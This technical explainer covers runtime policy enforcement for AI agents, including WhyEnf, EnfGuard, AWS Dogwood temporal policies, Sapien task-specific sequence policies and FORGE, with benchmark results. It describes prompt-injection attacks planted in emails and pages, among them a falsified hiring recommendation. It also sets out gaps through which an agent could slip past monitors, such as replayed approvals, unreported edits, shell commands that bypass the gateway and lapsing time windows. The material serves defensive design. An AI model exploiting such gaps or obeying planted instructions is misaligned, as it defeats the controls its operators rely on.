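To enforce the reworded rule, the monitor has to act when nothing else is happening. EnfPoly, an earlier tool from *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022), can cause and suppress actions, but only in response to an event. If the agent did nothing between 11:00 and 12:00, EnfPoly would have no occasion to step in. WhyEnf, which Hublet and colleagues introduced in 2024, can also act just before each tick of the clock. The company would tell it which events it can cause, which it can suppress and which it can only observe. The reworded rule is:

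```
error ⇒ eventually[60min] ( corrected ∨ withdrawn )
```

With a clock that ticks once a minute, WhyEnf's method would work as follows:

1. At 11:00 an officer reports an error. The monitor can only observe this event. It stores an obligation to have a correction or a withdrawal within 60 minutes.
2. At each tick it reduces the time left. At 11:01, 59 minutes remain, and it does nothing else.
3. If the agent publishes an approved correction at 11:40, the condition is met and the monitor drops the obligation.
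4. If there is still no correction at 12:00, no time remains. Just before the clock moves to 12:01, the monitor withdraws the announcement.

In the paper's example, a person asks a company on day 10 to delete their data. The company has 30 days to do so, and if it hasn't deleted the data by day 40, WhyEnf triggers the deletion.

Waiting until the last moment keeps the monitor transparent, because a correction at 11:59 still counts. But the system must be fast enough to finish between two ticks. Hublet and colleagues state the condition as:

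t > δ_S + 2δ_M + δ_E

Here t is the time between ticks, δ_S is the time the system needs to report events and carry out commands, δ_M is the time for one message between the system and the monitor, and δ_E is the monitor's own delay. If δ_S, δ_M and δ_E are 200, 50 and 100 milliseconds, the ticks must be more than 400 milliseconds apart. If the company's website takes ten minutes to remove a page, a one-minute clock is too fast, and the company should write a shorter deadline into the rule.

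Before monitoring starts, WhyEnf checks whether it can enforce the formula. If the company listed `withdrawn` as an event that the monitor can only observe, WhyEnf would reject the reworded rule. No algorithm can decide for every formula in this logic whether a monitor could enforce it, so the check accepts only formulas of certain forms.

Hublet and colleagues tried seven privacy rules, and WhyEnf accepted six. It rejected a rule that a company must eventually use any personal data it collects, because it could block uses of the data but not force them, and it couldn't block the collection. Another rule requires the company to delete the data eventually but sets no deadline. WhyEnf can enforce this rule only if someone chooses a deadline, and it may then delete data that the company would have deleted later. The team proved that, in their setting, a transparent monitor exists only for safety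 properties. This limit doesn't apply to the receipt example because its monitor holds actions back.

### How fast these monitors are

Hublet and colleagues measured WhyEnf's speed by replaying a log of 5,630 events that a real system recorded over 515 days, at up to millions of times the original speed. WhyEnf could keep up with each of the six rules at an average of 51 events per second, with a longest delay of 96 milliseconds. For the deletion rule alone, it could handle about 600 events per second with a longest delay of 19 milliseconds. The team had no access to the original system, so these figures exclude the time that system would need to carry out commands.

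A newer tool, EnfGuard, is faster and can also count events and add up amounts, which a rule such as "at most $3,000 in refunds a day" needs. Hublet, Lima and colleagues tested it on 39 policies in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025), and it enforced all but one in real time. It handled roughly 1,000 to 14,000 events per second with simpler rules, but only 20 to 200 when it had to compute totals or intervene often. The longest delay was under 20 milliseconds for most policies, though it reached 392 for one fraud-detection policy. The biggest improvement over WhyEnf was on a long formula that combined several privacy requirements, where speed rose from 25 to 810 events per second.

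None of these tests involved AI agents. An agent often takes seconds to choose its next call, so a delay of 20 or even 400 milliseconds would matter little. But a service that runs many agents could still reach the monitor's limit. If 1,000 agents each make a call every five seconds, the monitor has to process 200 events per second, about the most that EnfGuard managed with policies that rely heavily on totals.

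### Events and meanings that the monitor misses

All of these results assume that the monitor receives every relevant event. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels" of the system, and that the policy has to cover them all. Similarly, the agent's editing tool may report each edit to the announcement, but someone can also change the text by restoring an old version or updating a spreadsheet that feeds its tables. If the monitor receives no edit event for these changes, `¬edited since valid` stays true and the monitor lets the agent publish.

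Hublet, Basin and colleagues explain in *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (2025) that policies refer to abstract events such as "edit", while systems perform concrete actions such as writing to a file, so developers have to make sure that each action reports the right event. The system must also let the monitor intervene, and its interface determines which events the monitor can cause or suppress (*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, 2024). If the company's website has no command for removing a page, the monitor can't remove the page at 12:00.

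A monitor that receives every event can still miss important details about one of them. In rule 6, the event `corrected` might record that the agent published a new version after an error report. If the announcement overstated revenue and the agent fixed the headline but not the table below it, the event would still occur, and the monitor would drop the obligation. The company could define `corrected` more narrowly, for example by requiring the reported figure to change everywhere it appears, but no such test can show that the new figure is right. A second language model could compare the text with the accounts, but it could also make mistakes.

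Besanson (2026) accepts this limit in *SARC*, a framework for building such checks into agents' software. The software blocks forbidden actions only as far as its predicates, the tests for whether an action is forbidden, are correct. In a simulated purchasing task with 50 random starting points, exact predicates prevented every violation of the strict rules. When Besanson introduced errors into the predicates, some violations got through, in line with the error rate. Besanson chose the error rates, so the simulation doesn't show how often real predicates are wrong. Such mistakes are also hard to find afterwards, because an auditor who checks the log against the same faulty predicate will see nothing wrong.

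## How can a policy language be extended to look at past actions?

Cedar can't express "only after an approval" unless the application supplies the history. Temporal logic can, but most people who write company policies would struggle to read it. Dogwood, a language that AWS released in August 2026, puts temporal conditions inside Cedar policies. It keeps Cedar's permit and forbid rules, denies by default, and lets a forbid rule override a permit rule. AWS notes that every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, so a company can add conditions about the past only where it needs them.

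### A temporal clause in a refund policy

The online shop wants its agent to refund an order only after the warehouse has confirmed the return. If the two tools are called `CheckReturn` and `Refund`, the rule in Dogwood is:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refund",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"CheckReturn"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
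    output.orderId: context.input.orderId,
    output.received: true
  }
};
```

Everything before `when temporal` is ordinary Cedar. The new clause looks for a response from the warehouse check in the last 24 hours. That response must concern the order the agent now wants to refund and must show that the goods arrived. The line `eventResource: resource`, which AWS requires in every such condition, restricts the match to the gateway the agent is calling now.

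When the agent calls `Refund`, the monitor works as follows:

1. It takes the session's history and adds the new request.
2. It works out whether the temporal condition is true of that history.
3. It writes the result into a field of the context record.
4. Cedar evaluates the permit and forbid rules as usual, treating that field like any other attribute.
5. If Cedar allows the call, the tool runs and the monitor records the outcome.

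This works like the `approvedVersion` workaround, except that the policy itself defines how to calculate the attribute. An auditor can read the rule about order in the policy, and the company's programmers don't have to write code that tracks events. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's operators are shorthand for formulas in metric first-order temporal logic, so `formerly` and `since` mean the same as they did in the formulas for rules 1 to 3.

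The shop also needs a plain `permit` for `CheckReturn`. Without one, the monitor would deny every check by default, so no response would enter the history and the agent could never refund anything.

### Requests, responses and errors

The history contains three kinds of event. Each one includes the arguments of the call and the principal who made it.

| Event | When the monitor records it | Does it include the tool's output? |
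|---|---|---|
| `request` | The policy allows a call | No |
| `response` | The tool returns successfully | Yes |
| `error` | The policy denies a call, or the tool fails | No |

A response shows only that the tool worked. A warehouse reply that nothing has come back is also a successful response, so the policy above has to require `output.received: true`. An `error` can mean either that the monitor denied the call or that the tool crashed. One of AWS's examples forbids transfers for three minutes after the monitor has denied a balance lookup, but the same rule would also block transfers after the lookup tool had crashed.

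The choice between requests and responses can decide whether a rule works at all. Suppose the shop wants a cool-down of at least one minute between refunds:

```
forbid ( principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Refund", resource )
when temporal {
  formerly within 1m AgentCore::Action::"Refund"::response{
    eventResource: resource
  }
};
```

The agent requests its first refund at 10:00:00. The history contains no refund response, so the prohibition doesn't apply. The tool returns a response two seconds later. When the agent requests another refund at 10:00:30, the monitor finds that response and denies the call.

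If the policy matched `::request` instead, the monitor would wrongly deny the refund at 10:00:00. The history already includes the request being evaluated, so the monitor would count it as a refund request from the last minute. It would deny every later refund for the same reason, however long the agent waited. Matching responses avoids this problem because the current call doesn't have a response yet. But if the agent requested two refunds at the same moment, both would get through, because neither would have a response yet.

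### Single use, limits and exclusions

Suppose a manager's approval lasts an hour and covers one refund. This needs `since`:

```
when temporal {
  !AgentCore::Action::"Refund"::response{ eventResource: resource }
  since within 1h AgentCore::Action::"AskManager"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.approved: true
  }
}
```

The condition is true if a manager approved within the last hour and no refund has finished since then. A refund that fails doesn't use up the approval, because it produces an error instead of a response.

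In AWS's example of a single-use approval, a balance lookup takes the place of a manager's approval. An agent can look up a balance at any time, so it could renew its own permission before every transfer. The example is useful for its syntax, but a real approval has to come from a tool whose output the agent can't influence.

A limit on the number of calls is harder to read. This policy allows at most three refunds in 24 hours:

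```
forbid ( principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Refund", resource )
when temporal {
  exists (n: Long).
    (count for (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h
        (AgentCore::Action::"Refund"::request{ eventResource: resource }
          && tp(t)))) == n
    && n > 3
};
```

Here `tp(t)` gives the position t of each matching request in the history. The policy counts these positions as n and forbids the refund if n is greater than 3. Unlike the cool-down, this rule can safely match requests. The current request counts too, so the fourth refund request brings n to 4 and the monitor denies it.

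For a running total, the condition adds up an argument of each call:

```
  exists (refunded: Long).
    (sum dollars for (dollars: Long), (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h
        (AgentCore::Action::"Refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource, input.amount: dollars }
          && tp(t)))) == refunded
    && refunded > 3000
```

The position t distinguishes two refunds of the same amount. AWS's version ends in `>= 3000`, so it denies a third transfer of 1,000 because the total would reach 3,000. A shop that wants to allow a total of exactly $3,000 has to use `>` instead.

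The open-source language also has shorter forms of these, `count_within` and `sum_within`, and a third operator, `count_distinct_within`, which counts different values. A policy could use the third operator to require approvals from two different managers, but AgentCore's documentation lists only `count` and `sum`.

To make refunds and replacements mutually exclusive, the shop needs this policy and a second one with the two actions swapped:

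```
forbid ( principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Replace", resource )
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"Refund"::request{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.orderId: context.input.orderId
  }
};
```

The rule matches requests, so a refund request blocks a replacement even before the refund has finished. If the refund fails, the replacement stays blocked for up to a day, although the customer has received neither.

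The 24-hour window causes a more serious problem. It is the longest that AgentCore accepts, so a customer who gets a refund on Monday could also get a replacement on Wednesday. A short window is only inconvenient for a permission that depends on a past event, because the agent has to repeat the earlier step, but a prohibition that depends on a past event stops applying when the window ends.

### Rules 1 to 4 of the quarterly results

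The finance officer's approval has to enter the agent's history somehow. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes each history as belonging to one principal and one session ID. If an officer approved the announcement through her own account, the approval would not be in the agent's history. Suppose, then, that the agent has a `Review` tool, which sends a version of the announcement to an officer, waits for the decision and returns it. The policy for publication is:

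```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Publish",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  (!AgentCore::Action::"Edit"::request{ eventResource: resource }
    since within 24h AgentCore::Action::"Review"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      output.version: context.input.version,
      output.approved: true,
      output.independent: true })
  &&
  (!AgentCore::Action::"Publish"::response{ eventResource: resource }
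    since within 24h AgentCore::Action::"Review"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      output.version: context.input.version,
      output.approved: true,
      output.independent: true })
}
when {
  context.system.now >= datetime("2027-07-22T06:00:00Z")
};
```

The first `since` condition requires an approval with no later edit, and the second requires an approval with no later publication. If both are true, the latest approval satisfies both, so they can't be met by two approvals that each satisfy only one.

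For rule 1, the policy can check that an officer approved the version the agent wants to publish, but it can't easily check that the officer didn't write it. That would require comparing the approver in one past event with the editors in others, and AWS's examples compare past events only with the current request or with fixed values. The underlying logic allows such comparisons, as the earlier formula for `valid` shows, but AgentCore's documentation has no pattern for them. The `Review` tool therefore has to compare the officer with the document's list of authors and return the result as `independent`. The check would need that list even if the policy could compare past events with each other, because the agent's history doesn't include colleagues' edits.

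Those missing edits also weaken rule 2. If the agent edits the announcement, the approval lapses at once, because the policy matches the request to edit rather than the completed edit. But if a colleague turns version 7 into version 8 in a word processor, the monitor receives no event. The agent can't publish version 8, which nobody has approved, but it can still publish version 7, even though the colleague's edit should have cancelled that approval. The version check also works only if the publishing tool publishes exactly the version named in the call.

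Rule 3 only just fits, since its 24 hours equal the longest window. A company that wanted a Friday approval to last until Monday couldn't write that rule in AgentCore. Single use also depends on how `Review` works. Suppose the tool looks up stored decisions and doesn't ask for new ones:

1. Dev approves version 7 at 18:00 on the day before the results, and `Review` returns the decision.
2. The agent publishes version 7 at 07:00. The second `since` condition is now false, so the approval is used up.
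3. The agent calls `Review` again for version 7. The tool finds Dev's old decision and returns it.
4. The monitor records a new response, both conditions become true, and the agent may publish again.

The agent could renew an expired approval in the same way. The tool must therefore return each decision only once, as soon as the officer makes it, because the 24 hours start when the response enters the history. The company should also use `count` to prohibit more than one publishing request per minute, so that two simultaneous calls can't share an approval.

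The policy handles the public release in rule 4 with an ordinary Cedar condition on `context.system.now`, because AgentCore keeps clock conditions separate from temporal ones. The auditors need their own `permit`, with the first `since` condition and no release time. Temporal windows always run back from the present, so AgentCore can limit an agent to one publication in any 24 hours but not to one per calendar day. Windows tied to the clock were on AWS's roadmap at launch.

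### Rule 5 blocks too much, then too little

The company can stop the agent from emailing outsiders once it has asked for the accounts:

```
forbid ( principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"SendEmail", resource )
when temporal {
  !AgentCore::Action::"Publish"::response{ eventResource: resource }
  since within 24h AgentCore::Action::"ReadAccounts"::request{
    eventResource: resource
  }
}
unless { context.input.to like "*@company.example" };
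```

The prohibition ends when the agent publishes the announcement. Until then, it also blocks harmless emails to outsiders, as the Rego policy for this rule does. If the agent looks at the accounts again after publication, the prohibition restarts, even though the figures are now public.

It also has the same weakness as the rule on refunds and replacements. If the agent reads the accounts on Monday and the results come out on Thursday, the ban lapses on Tuesday, and for two days the agent may write to suppliers about figures that are still secret. A plain Cedar prohibition on outside email until the release time would prevent this, but it would apply whether or not the agent had read anything.

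AgentCore lets a policy combine these conditions with a check on content, such as a search for account numbers in the text of an email. The search would catch an account number the agent had pasted from the accounts, but not an order for an unusual number of boxes.

### Rule 6 and the roadmap

AWS's temporal policies don't call tools or direct the agent. The monitor evaluates them only when a call arrives, so if an officer reports an error at 11:00 and the agent makes no calls, the monitor does nothing at 12:00. As a partial substitute, the company could block the agent's other tools after an error report until the agent publishes a correction. The agent couldn't move on to other work, but it could still leave the error on the website.

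In August, AWS's roadmap included policies for handoffs between agents and liveness properties, which are rules about what must eventually happen. By December, the part of AWS's offering that covers agent rules still didn't include duties. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a new service that can check tool calls and block those that break a policy, but can't make an agent act. A language with liveness properties could state rule 6, but the monitor would still need its own command to run at the deadline, such as one that withdraws the announcement.

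### What the history costs

Unlike Cedar, Dogwood needs stored events, and evaluation can take longer as the history grows. How much longer depends on the rule. The monitor can update the `since` condition for rule 2 from its previous value, however long the session has lasted. For a running total over 24 hours, it has to keep each amount for a day. AgentCore reports how long each temporal evaluation takes, so a company can measure the delay for its own policies.

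When AWS launched temporal policies in August 2026, it set three limits:

| Limit in AgentCore | Value |
|---|---|
| Temporal policies per policy engine | 25 |
| Temporal operators per policy | 3 |
| Longest time window | 24 hours |

The company needs four temporal policies to express rules 1 to 5, and the policy for publication uses two of the language's three operators. The first limit would matter more to a company that put many agents under one engine. The third limit already affects rule 5.

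Temporal policies control an agent's actions only if the gateway and all the tools behind it are in the same AWS account and region. If calls pass through other software, such as another company's gateway, that software has to forward the token that AWS uses to connect actions in a session.

The biggest drawback is that temporal conditions lose Cedar's automated analysis. According to InfoQ, this is why AWS built a separate language instead of adding the conditions to Cedar.

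The company can limit the loss by moving the release time from the long policy above into a plain Cedar prohibition on publishing before 06:00 UTC. It can then analyse its plain policies on their own. A prohibition overrides every permission, so if the analysis shows that the plain prohibitions rule out early publication, no temporal permission can allow it.

The company has to rely on testing for the temporal rules themselves. AgentCore has a log-only mode, which records what a policy would have decided without blocking anything. A week of logs might show that an approval expires too early on some mornings. But the logs cover only the sequences of calls the agent made that week, and the agent may not have tried a dangerous sequence yet.

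### Later releases and use outside AWS

Dogwood is open source, but the interpreter AWS released in August was meant for exploring and testing the language, not for production. A company that wanted to enforce Dogwood policies therefore needed either AgentCore or its own engine. Later in the year, the AWS Open Source Blog introduced the Dogwood Local Engine for "temporal governance for agent actions". It evaluates policies on the user's side rather than in AWS's cloud service.

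Strands Box followed in October. It is a sandbox, an environment where an agent can run code without free access to the rest of the computer. Maldonado (2026), in *Strands Box, software abierto que aísla agentes de IA*, describes it as a developer preview that combines Dogwood policies with the isolation features of macOS. Zorz (2026), in *Strands Box*, explains that it checks what an agent has already done before letting it run commands or code or call other services.

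A sandbox can apply history conditions to actions that AgentCore can miss. AgentCore's gateway handles calls to tools, other agents and models, but only if the agent sends them through the gateway. A coding agent can delete a file with a shell command without going through it. A sandbox can check the command itself, so the agent has fewer ways around the policy.

AWS has also tried to make policies easier to write. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains how AgentCore can draft Dogwood from a plain-English description. Greenlight, which AWS previewed in December, uses a language model to draft rules from a company's documents and automated reasoning to flag rules that conflict. It then deploys the approved policies to AgentCore or Strands Box. Pogorelec doesn't say whether the automated reasoning covers temporal conditions. If it does,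 it would recover some of the analysis that Dogwood gives up.

Several companies plan to use Greenlight, including Delta Air Lines, which wants to verify that its agents follow the airline's policies. But Greenlight is an AWS service, so using it isn't the same as adopting Dogwood in their own software. The nearest case of that is OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, which the Cloud Native Computing Foundation accepted as a project in November (CNCF, 2026). *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives "a path to temporal policies" as one reason for choosing Cedar, along with the ability to compare policies automatically. So far, OpenShell has adopted Cedar but does not yet have temporal policies.

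## Can a policy of permitted sequences be written for each task?

The Dogwood policies for the quarterly results work because the company knows in advance what its agent is for. But a general-purpose assistant may sort an inbox in the morning and pay a bill in the afternoon. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, compare a request that such an assistant refund the person who sent the user money last week with a request that it summarize the user's inbox. The refund requires the `send_money` tool, but any payment made during the summary would be a mistake or a theft. A fixed policy has to allow the tool in both cases or in neither. A history condition doesn't help, because the agent's earlier calls don't show what the user asked for.

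### Writing the policy after the request

In 2025, Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian proposed writing a new policy for each request. In their system, Conseca, a language model turns the user's request into rules for that task, and a monitor enforces them. The model writes the policy before the agent opens any emails or web pages, so an attacker can't use those to plant instructions for the model. Its job is also short and well defined, which gives it less opportunity to drift.

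Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) object in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that nothing guarantees that such a policy reflects what the user wanted. Their monitor, FORGE, enforces only policies fixed before the agent starts. This keeps policy writing out of the part of the system that users have to trust, but FORGE can't adapt to a request that nobody foresaw.

The refund also shows why the rules may need information from the task itself. A model writes the policy when the user makes the request, before the sender and amount are known, so the policy can't name the recipient. Progent, another policy system for agents, allows or denies individual calls according to their arguments, and a model can rewrite its rules after a tool call based on the result. However, that result may contain an attacker's text.

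Sapien, which Google researchers published in October 2026, sets the criterion for a permitted value at the start and gets the value itself later. For example, the agent must first list last week's transactions, and may then pay only a sender who appears in that list.

### Regular expressions over tool calls

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of sequences. Programmers mostly use them to search text, but Sapien uses them to describe the tool calls an agent may make:

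```
read . send               read, then send
email_dev + email_ema     one or the other
search*                   any number of searches, including none
search+                   at least one search
(a . b) || (c . d)        both pairs, with their steps mixed in any order
```

The monitor allows a call if the history, with that call added, is the beginning of a permitted sequence. Under `read . send`, it blocks `send` as the first call but allows it after `read`.

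The last operator, called shuffle, is useful when a request contains several independent subtasks. Two subtasks of two steps each can be interleaved in six ways, and three such subtasks in 90. Without shuffle, the policy would have to list each order as an alternative.

A policy can also store a call's arguments and result in a variable, written `@name`, and use them in later checks. The checks are ordinary Python functions. If the company asks its agent to draft the quarterly results, get them approved and publish them, the policy might be:

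```
read_accounts . (edit+ . review@reviews)+
              . publish(version=PREDICATE(approved))

def approved(version):
    last = reviews[-1]
    return last.result["approved"] and last.args["version"] == version
```

The agent can publish only immediately after a review, so an edit cancels the approval, as rule 2 requires. The expression contains only one publication, so the agent can't use an approval twice. But the expression is too strict if the finance officer doesn't answer, because the agent can't send a second request for review without first making a needless edit. Replacing `review@reviews` with `(review@reviews)+` would fix this.

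Sapien has no operator for time. According to Tiffany and colleagues, its policies regulate which calls an agent may make, but not when. The company would need another policy for the 24-hour expiry and the 07:00 release. It would need one anyway, because Sapien doesn't check whether the request should be allowed. If an employee told the agent to publish an unapproved draft, Sapien would generate a policy that permits it. The company can run both policies and allow a call only if both permit it. Tiffany and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which a separate policy after Sapien's requires a person to confirm risky actions.

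The checks on values also have a gap, because each check in the paper's language receives only one argument of the proposed call. Suppose Ana sent the user $20 last week and Ben sent $900. A policy that checks the recipient and the amount separately would allow a payment of $900 to Ana, since she is one of the senders and $900 is one of the amounts.

### Holes in the policy and questions for a second model

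Some requests don't reveal what the agent will have to do. If a user says "do the tasks on my to-do list" and gives a web address, the agent might need any of its tools. A policy written in advance would have to permit all of those tools once the agent had fetched the page.

Sapien instead permits the agent to fetch that page and leaves a hole in the rest of the policy. Once the agent has the page, it calls a special tool to fill the hole. A function puts the page's text into an instruction, and the policy-writing model produces rules for the tasks listed on the page. In the paper's example, the tasks are to forward an invoice to the accounting department and to email Alice a summary of some notes. The new rules permit those two messages and no others.

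Filling the hole exposes the policy-writing model to outside text, which Sapien otherwise avoids. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has chosen to take tasks from the page, and that an attacker who can edit the list could simply add a task to it. This argument is convincing for the user's own list, but less so when the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a notice that someone else wrote.

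Python code can check that the summary goes to Alice, but not whether it is faithful to the notes. To check faithfulness, a policy can ask a language model a yes-or-no question, giving it only the notes and the proposed email. An instruction hidden in the notes might trick the model into answering yes. The agent could then send only one email, and only to Alice, because the policy's other rules would still apply.

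### Two inbox tasks in one automaton

Sapien turns each expression into an automaton like the two-state one for rule 2, but with stored values. Suppose the user asks the agent to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and to answer Bob's question. In simplified form, the policy is:

```
(search_emails@inv . forward_email(email_id=PREDICATE(is_acme_invoice)))
||
(search_emails@bob . reply_email(email_id=PREDICATE(is_bobs_question)))
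```

Each subtask has three states: not started, searched and finished. The automaton has a state for every pair of these, so nine in all. The policy doesn't restrict the search terms, since the agent might look for the invoice by typing "Acme" or "invoice". When the agent searches, the monitor therefore can't tell which subtask the search belongs to. It keeps both possibilities open until a later call rules one out:

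| Call | Possibilities that remain |
|---|---|
| Search for "Bob" (result 1) | Result 1 is for the invoice, or result 1 is for Bob's question |
| Search for "Acme" (result 2) | Result 1 is for the invoice and result 2 for Bob's question, or the reverse |
| Forward email 9 | Result 2 is for the invoice and result 1 for Bob's question |
| Reply to email 7 | The same, with both subtasks finished |

When the agent proposes to forward email 9, the monitor runs `is_acme_invoice` under each possibility. The check succeeds only if `inv` holds result 2, so the monitor allows the call and drops the other possibility. If it had assigned the first search to the invoice straight away, it would have wrongly blocked the call. When the agent then replies to email 7, the monitor looks for Bob's question in result 1.

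The policy permits exactly one search per subtask. If the search for "Acme" had found nothing, the monitor would have blocked a third search and the agent couldn't have finished.

### What a hijacked agent could still do

Security tests for agents usually plant malicious instructions in an email or a web page and count how often the agent obeys them. The result depends on both the model's resistance and the policy. To isolate the policy, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker controlled the agent completely, and checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every yes-or-no question got the answer the attacker wanted, and that a hole filled from the attacker's text permitted everything.

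For each attack, they checked whether the policy forbade a tool the attack needed. They also replayed known attacks, had the model Gemini 3.8 Flash search for a way through the policy, and decided the remaining cases by hand.

They used two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks involving workplace software, Slack, travel and banking. Pairing each task with every attack goal in the same setting gives 949 attacks. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks with more than 600 tools, but no attack goals, so the team wrote 212. In one, the agent has to compile interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to change a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire.

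The table compares policies of permitted sequences with a simpler policy in the style of Conseca, in which a model lists the tools that the task needs and the monitor blocks all others. It shows the share of attacks that each policy ruled out. The Toolathlon columns cover a random subset of 20 tasks and 40 attacks because running all four models on the full set would have cost too much.

| Model | AgentDojo: tool list | AgentDojo: Sapien | Toolathlon subset: tool list | Toolathlon subset: Sapien |
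|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |

Sapien ruled out 64.6% of the 212 Toolathlon attacks, leaving about 75 possible, and the tool list ruled out 32.4%. The team ran these attacks only with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tool list did much better on AgentDojo because many attacks there need a tool that the task doesn't. The team wrote the Toolathlon attacks around tools that the task does need, and a tool list can do little to stop those.

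The comparison somewhat favours Sapien, because its policy-writing model corrects its draft in a second pass, while the tool list comes from a single attempt. But a second pass over the tool list couldn't have closed most of the gap on Toolathlon, since a list of tool names can't restrict what the agent does with a tool it needs.

Most of the attacks that remained possible under Sapien depended on the meaning of a text (82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon). In the false hiring recommendation, for example, the agent has to write the file, and only its content is wrong. Some of these attacks involve no tool call. The goal of one AgentDojo attack is only to make the agent say a particular sentence to the user, and this attack accounts for 36% of the successful attacks on that benchmark.

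Another 16.1% on AgentDojo relied on reading tools, which Sapien often leaves unrestricted so that the agent can explore. That freedom also lets the agent visit a web address the attacker chooses.

The rest, 1.8% on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon, came from policies that could have been stricter. One specified which scheduled payment the agent could change, but not who the new recipient could be. Another had the wrong name for an argument, which left the real argument unrestricted.

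### Task success and added time

A policy can also be so strict that the agent fails at its task. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy, depending on the model. On the Toolathlon subset, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy.

Many of the failures happened because the model wrote the policy without seeing the data. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the hotel's name in the database was "London Luxury". In another case, the user asked to change a standing order for rent that the bank had stored as a one-time payment, and the check rejected the update.

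On Toolathlon, the tool list reduced task success more than Sapien did. A model that must permit a tool for all purposes or not at all will often leave out a risky tool. In an AgentDojo task with an emailed to-do list, the model left out `send_email`, and the agent failed because one item required a reply. Sapien left a hole in its policy, and the rules that filled it permitted an email only to the person who had sent the list.

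On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84% of blocked calls within one retry. On AgentDojo, the monitor blocked only 54 calls in 388 runs, but the agent followed 17 of them with a permitted call. These blocks mostly affected the task's main action, such as changing a payment, which the agent had no other way to perform.

Sapien's main drawback is that it makes tasks slower. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy. AgentDojo tasks took 66 to 144 seconds on average, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 without a policy. Most of the extra time goes into writing the policy, whereas a check that uses only code takes less than a millisecond. The company could avoid most of the delay by writing one policy for its quarterly results and reusing it. It could then have someone review the policy before using it, which is hardly practical when every request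 gets a new policy.

### Translating a written policy

A model can also translate a company's existing English rules into formulas. Kamath and colleagues report that leading models can do this for Agent-C's language. But someone still has to notice when a formula differs from the sentence it translates, which is difficult even for experts. Kamath and colleagues call their own refund formula "a faithful formal translation" of the shop's policy, although it would accept a stranger's gift card.

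Palumbo and colleagues measured how well translated policies work in practice. FORGE's policies are in Datalog, a logic language that originated in database research, and can refer to the earlier events that may have influenced an action. The translation works as follows:

1. A model splits the English policy into numbered requirements and writes rules for each. The software checks that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a requirement.
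2. A model that hasn't seen the English text describes each rule in words and compares that description with the requirement. Hiding the text makes it less likely to read the intended meaning into a faulty rule.
3. The software checks the rules' assumptions about names and message formats against recorded runs. A rule that refers to a field that doesn't exist would never apply, and would produce no error.
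4. A model acts as a judge and decides, from the English policy, whether each recorded call should have gone ahead. The pipeline revises the rules until they agree with the judge, or until someone finds that the judge was wrong.

The team translated an airline's customer-service policy five times, using recordings of ten tasks to build the rules. They then tested each version in 15 runs across three other tasks. With the translated policies, agents succeeded in 67 of 75 runs, or 89.3%. They succeeded in all 15 runs with the researchers' handwritten policy and with each of the two best translations, but in 10 of 15 with the worst. Five earlier translations, from a different version of the pipeline, had an average success rate of 85.3%.

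Seven of the eight failures occurred on one task, in which the monitor blocked a legitimate cancellation. In simplified form, the airline's policy is:

may_cancel = business_class ∨ cancelled_by_airline ∨ booked_within_24h ∨ (insured ∧ covered_reason)

A customer needs a covered reason, such as illness or bad weather, only if they are relying on travel insurance. The faulty translations required a covered reason for every cancellation, so they blocked customers who qualified in another way. Some also required the customer's latest message to confirm the cancellation.

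All five translations had agreed with the judge on every recorded call. But the recording contained only three attempts to cancel, and the judge counted all three as violations. A rule that forbade every cancellation would have matched the judge's verdicts just as well. The translator and the judge also used the same model, so if the model misread a sentence the same way in both roles, they would agree despite the mistake.

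Success on three tasks gives only a rough idea of how often translations are wrong, and it mainly detects rules that block too much. A missing prohibition has no effect in a test unless the agent tries the forbidden action, and even then the score may not reflect it. In 17 test runs without FORGE, agents looked up a shop's products before identifying the customer, which the shop's policy forbids, but the benchmark gave 13 of those runs full marks.

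### AWS's authoring tool

AgentCore offers a similar translation into Cedar and Dogwood. It needs the English rules and a list of the agent's tools, with their arguments and results. According to AWS, a model splits the text into separate rules, sets aside those that Dogwood can't express and translates the rest. A compiler then checks each policy's syntax and names, and returns any errors to the model for another attempt. AWS gives no accuracy figure in its description, and advises the person responsible for the rules to compare each policy with the sentence it came from.

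The tool would set aside the company's rule 6, which requires an action, and any rule about weekends or public holidays, since Dogwood has no calendar. This would prevent a model from turning a rule that Dogwood can't express into a policy that compiles but enforces something else.

The other rules need more exact wording. Under Rule 2, any later edit cancels the approval, but the rule doesn't specify whether a failed edit counts. AWS suggests stating whether a rule applies to attempts or outcomes, how long its time window is, and what it counts. "Three transfers per hour", for example, could mean three per customer or three per account.

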